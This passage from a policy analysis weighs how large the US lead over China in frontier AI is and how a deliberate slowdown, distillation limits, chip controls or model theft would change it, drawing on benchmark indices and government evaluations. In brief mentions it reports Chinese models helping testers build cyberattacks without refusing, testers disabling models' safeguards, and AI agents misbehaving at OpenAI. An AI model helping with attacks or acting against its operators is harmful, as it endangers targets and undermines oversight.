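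The Leuven group's model better fits a country well ahead of its rival, and it counts against the claim that no lead is large enough to justify slowing down. Suppose a hawk thinks defeat would be total and exactly as bad as losing control of AI (*W* = 1, *C* = 0). Suppose also that the leader would win 95% of the time if both sides took the same precautions. If both sides race, the leader still wins 95% of the time but loses control in 15% of those wins, which leaves an 81% chance of a good outcome. If the leader takes full precautions while the rival sprints, it wins only 81% of the time, but always safely. With any larger lead, even this hawk should choose the precautions.

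The hawk can avoid this conclusion by putting the chance of losing control well below 15%. He can also deny that the US is anywhere near 95%. Nobody has a method for converting a lead of some months, or a ninefold advantage in chips, into such a probability.

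## How large the leads are and how they are measured

To estimate a leader's chance of winning, analysts first have to estimate how long its lead is. That estimate depends on which tests they trust, how fast they expect scores to rise and which day they count from. These choices can change the estimated American lead over China by several months, and they can change which American company appears to be ahead.

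### From points to months

These calculations usually use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from 41 tests, known as benchmarks. Most models have been tested on only some of them, so Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several. Doing well on harder benchmarks gives a model a higher index score. A single benchmark would not be useful for long, because the best models usually reach the top of its scale within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

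The scale is arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the organisation chose to give Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150 points. A point can still stand for a length of time, because the best score has risen quite steadily. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, it has gone up by about 14 points a year, on Epoch AI's estimate from data of September 1, 2026. An earlier Epoch estimate was about 15. The conversion is then

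lead in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 points and Anthropic's best model scored 165. At 14 or 15 points a year, that two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress.

Those seven weeks are well within the error of the index. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the top model in its data of September 1, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, about three points either way. If the errors in two such scores were independent, the gap between them would have to exceed about four points, or three and a half months, for us to be confident it was real. Some of the errors probably cancel when both models have taken the same tests, so the threshold may be lower. But a two-point gap is weak evidence that OpenAI was ahead, and the two companies were level on the Artificial Analysis index that month.

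The conversion also assumes that progress continues at its recent speed. Before the reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a two-point lead would equal four months.

A rival may also have its next model almost ready, in which case the field's average speed is a poor guide to when the rival will catch up. On May 28, 2026, Anthropic's best model in Epoch's data scored slightly below one that OpenAI had released 12 weeks earlier. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took the lead. OpenAI made ten of the 13 models that took first place on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, Google made two and Anthropic made one, but OpenAI's long time in first place doesn't mean it was ever far ahead.

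### Counting back to a date

People who compare countries usually measure the lead by finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score, rather than by converting points to months. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, scored 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 on February 5, and its GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on March 5. The US therefore passed Kimi K3's level between those dates, 4.4 to 5.3 months before Kimi K3's release. Converting points to months gives a similar answer, since Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, or 4.4 months at 14 points a year.

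The uncertainty in Kimi K3's score affects the estimated lead more than the choice between these methods does. If its true score is at the bottom of the 90% interval, the first better American model dates from December 2025, seven months before Kimi K3. If its true score is at the top, the first better American model dates from late April, less than three months before Kimi K3.

The same calculations on Epoch's data for four other Chinese models show that the two methods don't always agree so well.

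| Chinese model | Released | Points behind the best American model | Months behind, counting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.6 | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 12.5 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | June 2026 | 10.5 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 trailed the best American score by about the same number of points, but GLM-5.2 was further behind in months. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, the first reasoning models had just raised that score by almost 13 points in half a year, so a large gap had opened quickly. DeepSeek closed most of it within weeks by releasing its own reasoning model.

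### Estimates of the American lead over China

Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, so the average is a poor guide to the gap at any given time.

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). To combine the results, CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of the model solving the task is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

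CAISI (2026) estimated that the best American model, GPT-5.5, had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. CAISI also expressed this gap as about eight months, because DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's model performed similarly to an American model from December 2025 overall, and to one from February 2026 in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covered only the hacking ability of open-weight models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier.

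| Source | What it compared | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models on the whole index | Since 2023 | 7 on average, 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all fields tested | July 2026 | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | July 2026 | About 4 |
| UK AISI | Two open-weight models, hacking only | Summer 2026 | 4 to 7 |

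The newest estimate is longer. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months in late November.

The table's figures of eight months in April and four in July cover different companies and different skills, so they don't show that the lead shrank. The ECI result for DeepSeek V4 Pro closely matches CAISI's. The model scored 149.2 on the index, just below GPT-5's 150. But Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, released the same week, 151 points, which would put it only five or six months behind. The size of the US lead over China therefore depends on which Chinese company's model an evaluator picks, and the best Chinese company keeps changing. In November 2025, CAISI had named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model.

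UK AISI's figure does show a trend, because the institute used the same approach throughout. It had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. But its result covers only hacking, and only models that anyone can download.

The agreement between the ECI and CAISI is reassuring but not fully independent evidence, since some of the same public benchmarks go into both.

### What release dates hide

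All of these estimates count from public releases, so the measured lead can change abruptly. On July 15, 2026, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, whose score OpenAI had passed seven months earlier. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the lead fell to less than four and a half months, although no laboratory had made a breakthrough overnight. By September 1, with no better Chinese model in Epoch's data, the lead was back to almost six months.

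These jumps make headlines. A day after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index that month. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

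Timing may also help explain an odd result from Epoch AI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points should equal almost seven months. If Epoch measured the lag in months when each open model caught up with an older closed one, it recorded the lag at its shortest, whereas the average gap in points would include the weeks when closed models pulled ahead again.

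Public release dates also leave out the models that American labs keep for internal use. Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The two months are one writer's personal estimate, but the direction of the correction seems right. Epoch's list does not include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, that model scored 57% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5, a leading public model at the time, scored 41%.

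### How the testing changes the score

A model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives it the test and tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

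The foundation regards 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, since every company's model can use the standard harness. But the higher score may better reflect what OpenAI can do with Astra, because OpenAI is unlikely to use the model without its own tools. Comparing one company's score on a tailored harness with a rival's score on the standard one is misleading. Here, it would have added 37 points to Astra's advantage without any change to the model.

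Smaller choices in testing also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt from Zhipu, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24.4% in a joint British and American evaluation later that month.

Developers tend to choose favourable conditions when they test their own models. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models from two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its tests before seeing the results, estimated the lag at eight months. On coding, Zhipu ranked GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's spring models, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model on a private software test.

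Labs outside China do this too. SPAR, a research project that compared 194 pairs of results up to March 2026, found that labs' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. This bias largely cancels out if an analyst uses self-reported scores for both countries, but not if the analyst compares one country's self-reported scores with independent scores for the other. SPAR also found that the measured gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

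Models can also do well on public tests because the questions, or close copies of them, were in their training data. CAISI guards against this with private tests such as PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The larger gap on PortBench could mean that DeepSeek had trained on public tests, but it doesn't prove this.

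But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same pair of scores as DeepSeek, 73% and 41%, so PortBench may simply be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. It is still safer to measure a lead with private tests, even when the results aren't proof that anyone cheated.

When a test becomes so easy that models score near the top, a point or two of luck can reverse their ranking. On CAISI's three sets of competition math problems for school students, DeepSeek V4 Pro and every American model in the comparison scored at least 90%. On one of those sets, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95%, although Mythos Preview was far ahead in hacking and software.

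*A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates this effect with a toy model. A score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level problems, would imply an ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75. A score of 95% would suggest 176, plus or minus 4. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the margin of error grows from less than three weeks of progress to more than three months. The author warns readers not to trust the exact curves, and Epoch's full index put GPT-6 Astra at 167, well below the toy model's range for a 95% score.

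### Gaps that differ by skill

An average over many tests can hide very different gaps on individual ones. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* reports that Kimi K3 came third on an index combining nine evaluations, first in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see), and ninth on a general ranking for text and writing.

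In hacking, however, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models achieved the most severe kind of attack, which gives the attacker full control of the target, on 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

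These figures are compatible with a lag of only a few months because American scores were rising so fast. GPT-5.5, from April, had scored 41% in CAISI's earlier tests, not very far above Kimi K3. A short lead in time can mean a very wide gap in capabilities, which is what people who fear a sudden advantage worry about.

The lead in coding is harder to judge because public and private tests give different results. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding by agents, and that this may be the most important skill for safety, since AI that writes software well can help build its successor. Public coding tests support the view that the gap is small. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models both scored little more than half as much as the best American models. Measuring the lead in automated AI research would therefore need more tests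 that no developer has seen.

### Why points, months and chips disagree

The smallest published gaps are percentages. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. But a percentage means little when a scale has no natural zero. On Epoch's ECI, Kimi K3's score was also about 3% below Claude Fable 5's, and by date it was more than four months behind. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 8% without any change in the models. On the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best Chinese model was 28% below the best American one.

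Ranking the same parties by compute can give yet another order. In Epoch's data of September 1, Moonshot's best model scored 157.3 and Google's 157.1, so they were effectively tied. Moonshot had roughly 300 employees and was short of chips, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Google is one of the world's largest owners of computing power, so a ranking by chips would put it far ahead.

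The measures differ because a compute ratio describes what a developer could do from now on, a score describes the best model it has released, and a lag in months depends on how fast both countries have moved so far. The country behind can keep that lag short by building on the leader's work. An estimate that ChinaTalk cites, based on the compute ratio alone, would put China about 13 months behind, almost twice the measured lag.

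People can therefore easily pick a measure to suit their argument, citing the compute ratio if they want the US to slow down or 3% if they want it to hurry.

### From the laboratory to use

A country with the best model can still get less out of AI than its rival, partly because of price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, in five of seven CAISI tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A company that needs AI to sort invoices may be better off with a six-month-old model that costs half as much.

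But the cost advantage of Chinese models can shrink. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Moonshot's earlier models were much cheaper.

Access can also reverse a lead. The British and American testers measured the American models' full abilities by switching off their outer safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 helped the testers develop attacks without refusing, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. A weaker Chinese model could therefore be more useful to a criminal hacker than an American model that performs better in tests.

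Military and intelligence uses depend on things that benchmarks leave out, such as how many copies a government can run, whether its agencies have built AI into their work, and how the other side defends itself. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest public American model completed it in six or seven.

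If the attacker can easily try many times and the defender doesn't notice failures, this difference shrinks. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. The difference grows again if the first failure alerts the defender, but the simulation had no active defenders, so it didn't test this. The value of a lead in model quality to an army or a spy agency could therefore vary between operations, and measuring the lead in months doesn't capture that variation.

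### What evidence a claim of "a significant lead" would need

Anthropic's policy does not define "a significant lead". Anyone who claimed one would have to name the rival and the skill, because Anthropic could be months ahead of Moonshot in hacking while being level with OpenAI in every skill.

The evidence should come from several tests that the companies haven't seen, where the best score is well below the maximum and each model's harness is treated the same way. The gap should be larger than the measurement error. On the ECI, that means roughly four points, or three and a half months, unless the developers can show that their models' errors largely cancel. By Amodei's account, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the ECI may be unable to detect most leads between American companies.

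A single snapshot wouldn't be enough to establish a lead, since Anthropic's apparent lag behind OpenAI in May disappeared within two weeks. A lead that lasts through the rival's next release or two would be better evidence, and knowing what the rival has trained but not released would be better still. Evaluators with employee-level access to both companies could provide that information if the companies let them compare their findings.

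The claim that the US leads China in general AI capability is well supported, because Epoch and CAISI both find a lead and Epoch finds one in every year since 2023. The length of the lead is much less certain. Estimates for 2026 range from about four to nine months, and the error in a single model's score can push the low end below three. A government that planned to give up six months of its lead would need the low end to be above six, and so far it isn't.

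No outside evaluator works inside a Chinese lab, so estimates of China's unreleased models rely on its labs' habit of releasing strong models quickly, often with the weights. This habit makes their progress unusually easy for foreigners to check. If Chinese labs began withholding their best models, as American companies do, the measured American lead would grow even if the real lead were shrinking.

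## What happens to the lead when the leader slows

Estimates of the American lead describe the gap up to now, but a government considering a slowdown needs to know how long China would take to catch up once American companies were moving more slowly. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the useful question is what the gap would become if the US slowed down.

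If Chinese labs kept their old speed, a leader seven months ahead would be only one month ahead after spending a year at half speed. But Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models, so they would probably slow down too.

### A rival that slows down as well

Let *u* be the rival's speed as a fraction of its former speed. In *T* months the leader makes *vT* months' worth of progress and the rival makes *uT*, so the lead that remains is

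*L* − (*u* − *v*)*T*

If the rival drops to three-quarters of its former speed, four months of lead remain after the year instead of one. If it drops to half speed, like the leader, all seven remain.

How far the rival slows depends on how much of its progress comes from following the leader. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the US through distillation, purchased training material, espionage and smuggled chips. Smuggled chips keep working however fast American labs go, so only the part that depends on fresh American research belongs in the calculation. If that part supplies a share *s* of the rival's progress and shrinks in step with the leader's speed, then

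*u* = (1 − *s*) + *sv*

If *s* and *v* are both one half, *u* is 0.75. The total delay possible before the rival passes the leader also rises from *L* to *L*/(1 − *s*), which is 14 months instead of seven.

The AI Futures Project's estimates give a similar share. The group expects that if the US halted, China would take a year to make four to eight months' worth of progress. China would then be moving at between a third and two-thirds of its former speed, so *s* is in the same range.

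### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made the best-known estimate of what Chinese labs gain from copying, reasoning in three steps. ChinaTalk gives the fullest account of the estimate.

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs.
2. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that ratio should put the Chinese labs about 13 months behind. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that IFP used the Epoch Capabilities Index for this step.
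3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about three and a quarter months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is reassuringly close to what evaluators measure, although errors in the 13-month and 6.5-month estimates could cancel out.

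IFP had little evidence for calibrating the third step. Some of it came from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from the Qwen family on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of science questions. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9% and 33.8%, so a very small model can't learn everything its teacher can do.

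Translating such scores into compute is difficult. Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much compute to reach the same score on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on another mathematics test. Epoch AI distrusts results that vary so much between tests, and looks for models that kept their abilities across many. One is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten.

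IFP's factor of four fits that guess, but both rest on experiments in which a developer copied skills into a smaller model, often measuring the results on only a few tests. Nobody has published a controlled test of how much the same method helps a company build a broadly capable model close to the frontier.

### Doubts about the half

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay, accepts that distillation, or training on answers from frontier models, gives a lab a cheap head start in reasoning. It disputes the popular view that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress, and denies that losing access to those answers would slow that progress substantially. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and points to Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise.

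The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* infers that Chinese models depend heavily on copying American ones, because they have stayed a few months behind since early 2025. It argues that a regular cycle of copying and releasing explains this better than independent innovation would. The inference is weak, because two countries whose compute grew at the same rate would also keep a steady gap, which is how Epoch AI explains the gap.

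Drafting includes waiting for training data to get cheaper as well as copying model outputs. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes part of the Chinese lag as a delay in access that ends when a supplier's exclusive deal expires. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that drafting as a whole shortens the lag by slightly more than 6.5 months, and that without it Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of about seven.

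Ideas spread too, but in both directions. Epoch AI notes that academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. American labs can read Chinese papers as easily as Chinese labs can read American ones. Even a lab that learns of a new method the day a rival releases it may need three months to train a model that uses it.

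The Chinese company ByteDance has tried to do without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that they must not distil other companies' models. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, he acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind. A simple comparison of the company's position before and after July can't show how much copying is worth, though, because AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says ByteDance had banned the distillation of closed models since 2023.

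### Catching up and passing

Zhang's reason for the ban was that he thought distillation would let a company keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead, since a lab can't copy a model that nobody has built.

Suppose Chinese labs would be 14 months behind on their own resources and drafting halves the gap to seven. The US then spends a year at half speed and loses six months of progress. The Chinese labs would now be eight months behind on their own resources. If drafting still halves the gap, they trail by four months, the same result as with *u* = 0.75.

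If drafting instead still supplies seven months' worth of progress, they trail by only one month, as if they had never slowed down. IFP's estimate fits either assumption because it describes the gap at one moment, not how fast the gap would change.

In both cases, though, China can't pass the US until it has made up the 14 months by its own efforts. If the US moved at half speed, that would take 28 months. How close China gets before then depends on how drafting works, and the size of the remaining gap matters a great deal to a government that wants a reserve.

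### Limiting what the labs can use

ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts inputs or methods, for example by capping the compute labs may use for research or by limiting the use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would then lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

If each doubling of compute is worth three and a quarter months, as IFP's conversion suggests, each halving should shorten the lead by about as much.

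| Research compute that American labs keep | Advantage over Chinese labs | Lag from compute alone | Lag after distillation recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The gaps would settle at these sizes if compute kept growing at the same rate in both countries. So capping the US at a fixed share of a growing stock of chips would reduce its lead once, whereas holding progress itself to half speed would reduce the lead further every month.

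Halving research compute would leave most of the lead intact. But the AI Futures Project's quota would allow only about 5% of compute for making models more capable. If labs now spend about half their compute on this work, as Gan assumes, that would be a tenfold cut and would leave the US roughly a month ahead.

A limit on automated research slows the leader only slightly while AI is a modest help to researchers, but much more once AI does most of the research.

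### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other case, labs keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. Chinese labs then have to learn from older American models. If drafting is worth about six months and American labs hold their models for an extra six, Chinese labs lose roughly six months of fresh material, and the balance between the countries may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap could even widen.

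This could happen under the same assumptions as before, that the Chinese labs would be 14 months behind without drafting and that drafting closes half the distance to the best public model. After a six-month hold, the public American model is eight months ahead of where the Chinese labs would be alone. Drafting halves that gap, leaving them four months behind the public model and ten months behind the American lab's internal model.

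| What the US does | Lead of its best internal model | Lead of its best public model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 months | 7 months |
| A year at half speed | 4 months | 4 months |
| A six-month hold on releases | 10 months | 4 months |
| Both | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |

To keep the comparison simple, the table leaves out the two months or so for which ChinaTalk thinks American labs already hold models back.

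The lead shown on public leaderboards shrinks even when the real lead grows, so people who follow them would see China closing in and might call for an end to the policy just as it was working. Companies would also lose some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that most of it would go to Chinese labs.

A release delay preserves the lead because it doesn't slow research inside the lab, so by ChinaTalk's definition it isn't pacing. Combining a release delay with a slowdown would recover part of the lead lost to the slowdown, about a month and a half in the table.

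The calculation no longer holds if Chinese labs can draw on more than public models. Each month a finished model stays unreleased gives spies another month to steal it.

### Cutting off the copying

American companies have begun to restrict distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software that flags suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90–99% less data. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

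Cutting the data by 90% would not necessarily cut the benefit by 90%. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused, may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Cutting that by 90–99% would leave 1 to 10 billion, a range that includes the roughly 4 billion tokens used in DeepSeek's R1 experiments.

ChinaTalk gives other reasons for doubt. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, the actions a model takes on a customer's computer stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese lab can check the resulting code by running it.

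If the defences did work, the US lead would grow from seven months towards 14, which is roughly what IFP expects. Its August report cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to a lead it puts at eight months. Tighter chip controls could add several more months, for a total of over two years in the best case.

But if China copied less, it would also slow down less when the US did. With no drafting at all, *u* is 1, and a year at half speed would reduce a 14-month US lead to eight months. The US would be further ahead at every point than if copying had continued. Its lead would still run out after 28 months at half speed, because that date depends on China's own resources.

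Cutting off the copying might even bring the date forward by pushing Chinese labs to do more original research. Hindustan Times suggests that American labs may come to regret it, and compares China to a water-skier who can't overtake the boat that pulls him. But if Chinese labs can advance on their own and copy to save resources, letting them copy won't reliably keep them behind. The better argument for blocking distillation is that it gives the US a larger reserve during the slowdown.

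### Why the compute ratios differ

The nine-to-one ratio Parrack relies on compares whole countries, while IFP's sixteen-to-one ratio compares only the chips the top labs can use. For both to be right, American labs must have a larger share of their country's compute than Chinese labs have of theirs.

National figures vary too. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of a little over six. IFP's August report puts the ratio at ten. IFP estimates that American and allied firms make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does, but China also has access to foreign chips through approved sales, smuggling, foreign manufacturing for front companies and cloud services. 80,000 Hours projects that about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute will come from American chips by the end of 2027.

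Parrack also compares one leading American lab with one Chinese counterpart and arrives at a ratio of about 3.5 to one. That ratio depends heavily on which Chinese lab is chosen. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so Parrack's counterpart is presumably a much richer company.

IFP's conversion of compute into months shows what depends on the choice. The table assumes a measured lead of seven months.

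| Comparison | Ratio | Lag from compute alone | Drafting is then worth | Lead left after a year at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top labs, IFP | 16 | 13 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Countries, IFP in August | 10 | 10.8 months | 3.8 months | 3.1 months |
| Countries, Parrack | 9 | 10.3 months | 3.3 months | 2.9 months |
| One lab each, Parrack | 3.5 | 5.9 months | Nothing | 1 month |

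If the lab-to-lab ratio is the right one, compute alone nearly accounts for the measured lead, which leaves no sign of drafting. Chinese labs would then continue at full speed when the US slowed. IFP's conversion may not suit every kind of ratio, so the rows are rough estimates. Still, the claim that Chinese labs owe half their position to copying also depends on a particular count of chips.

### Parrack's case that the US can afford it

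Parrack's argument depends less on copying, because he thinks the compute advantage amounts to a lead of several years. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. On that estimate, an American lab could cut its research compute to less than 30% of the present level and still match its Chinese counterpart's speed. If it kept twice as much compute as the counterpart, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and could spend more than 40% of its present research compute on safety and security.

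This is the most optimistic calculation in the debate, but if American labs really do research 1.9 times as fast, they should have pulled steadily away. Chinese models have instead stayed about seven months behind on average. Drafting could explain that if a Chinese lab makes about 53% of the American lab's progress by itself and copies the rest, which again puts the copied share near one half. Another possible explanation is that the leader works on harder problems because it is ahead, since Parrack's 1.9 applies only to labs with equally capable models.

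If drafting is the explanation, an American lab that slowed to 53% of its speed would match the pace its rival could manage alone, but the rival would still be copying. By the formula for *u*, the rival would run at about 78% of its former speed, and a seven-month lead would last about 28 months. To hold its lead indefinitely at 53%, the US would have to stop the copying, so Parrack's case depends on security as much as on chips.

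He also argues that pacing may slow a lab only slightly. By late October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a racing lab loses two months in every 12 to such setbacks, it moves at 83% of the maximum speed, only eight percentage points faster than a careful lab at 75%. This argument holds only if pacing prevents the setbacks, because a slower lab that ran its tests in the same leaky environments would have accidents too.

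Parrack also calculates how much compute would remain for other uses. If China put half its chips into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left as China. If three American labs each matched China's entire research effort, the US would have 15 times as much left.

### Pooled compute

A nine-to-one national lead in compute protects the US only if its labs can use it. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute in one project and the US can't. By his lab-to-lab ratio, the leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese company. If the Chinese company holds less than about 29% of China's chips, a project that pooled all of those chips would have more compute than any American company.

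The US could respond if China pooled its compute. A lab with a ninth of the American total would match the entire Chinese stock, and the government could help a company reach that share. Pooling would also be hard for China, because many of its labs use chips in Malaysia and Singapore that belong to other companies, and a state project couldn't easily move those chips to China. But a pooled Chinese project would be most dangerous during a slowdown, when a cap on research compute limited each American lab to much less than it owned. Regulators would need to know about the project in time to raise the cap.

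### Failed export controls

Chips take longer to move than models, so failing chip controls would probably give more warning than the theft of a model. If the American compute advantage fell from ninefold to twofold, the lag implied by compute alone would drop from about ten months to about three, by IFP's conversion. Chinese labs could also copy models better, because a larger student model can learn more from its teacher.

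US chip controls were getting tighter at the end of 2026. The Commerce Department had restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies in foreign data centres, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases for lack of chips. DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's processors. China's own chip production is unlikely to close the gap quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, since the most advanced chipmaking machines come from a single Dutch company. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years and is less sure after that.

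A slowdown of a year or two fits inside that period. A much longer slowdown would need an agreement with China, or controls that outlast several changes of government.

### Stolen models

IFP says that well-resourced states can steal model weights and that AI companies can't currently stop them. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory for this reason. He counts better security among the benefits of pacing because labs would have time to install it.

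A leader whose model was stolen could rebuild its lead if it still had more chips. If American labs can do research 1.9 times as fast as the thief at full speed, then starting level and with no further thefts, they would regain almost six months of lead in a year, but none at half speed. So a government that plans to slow its labs down needs to be able to detect a theft and then speed the labs up again.

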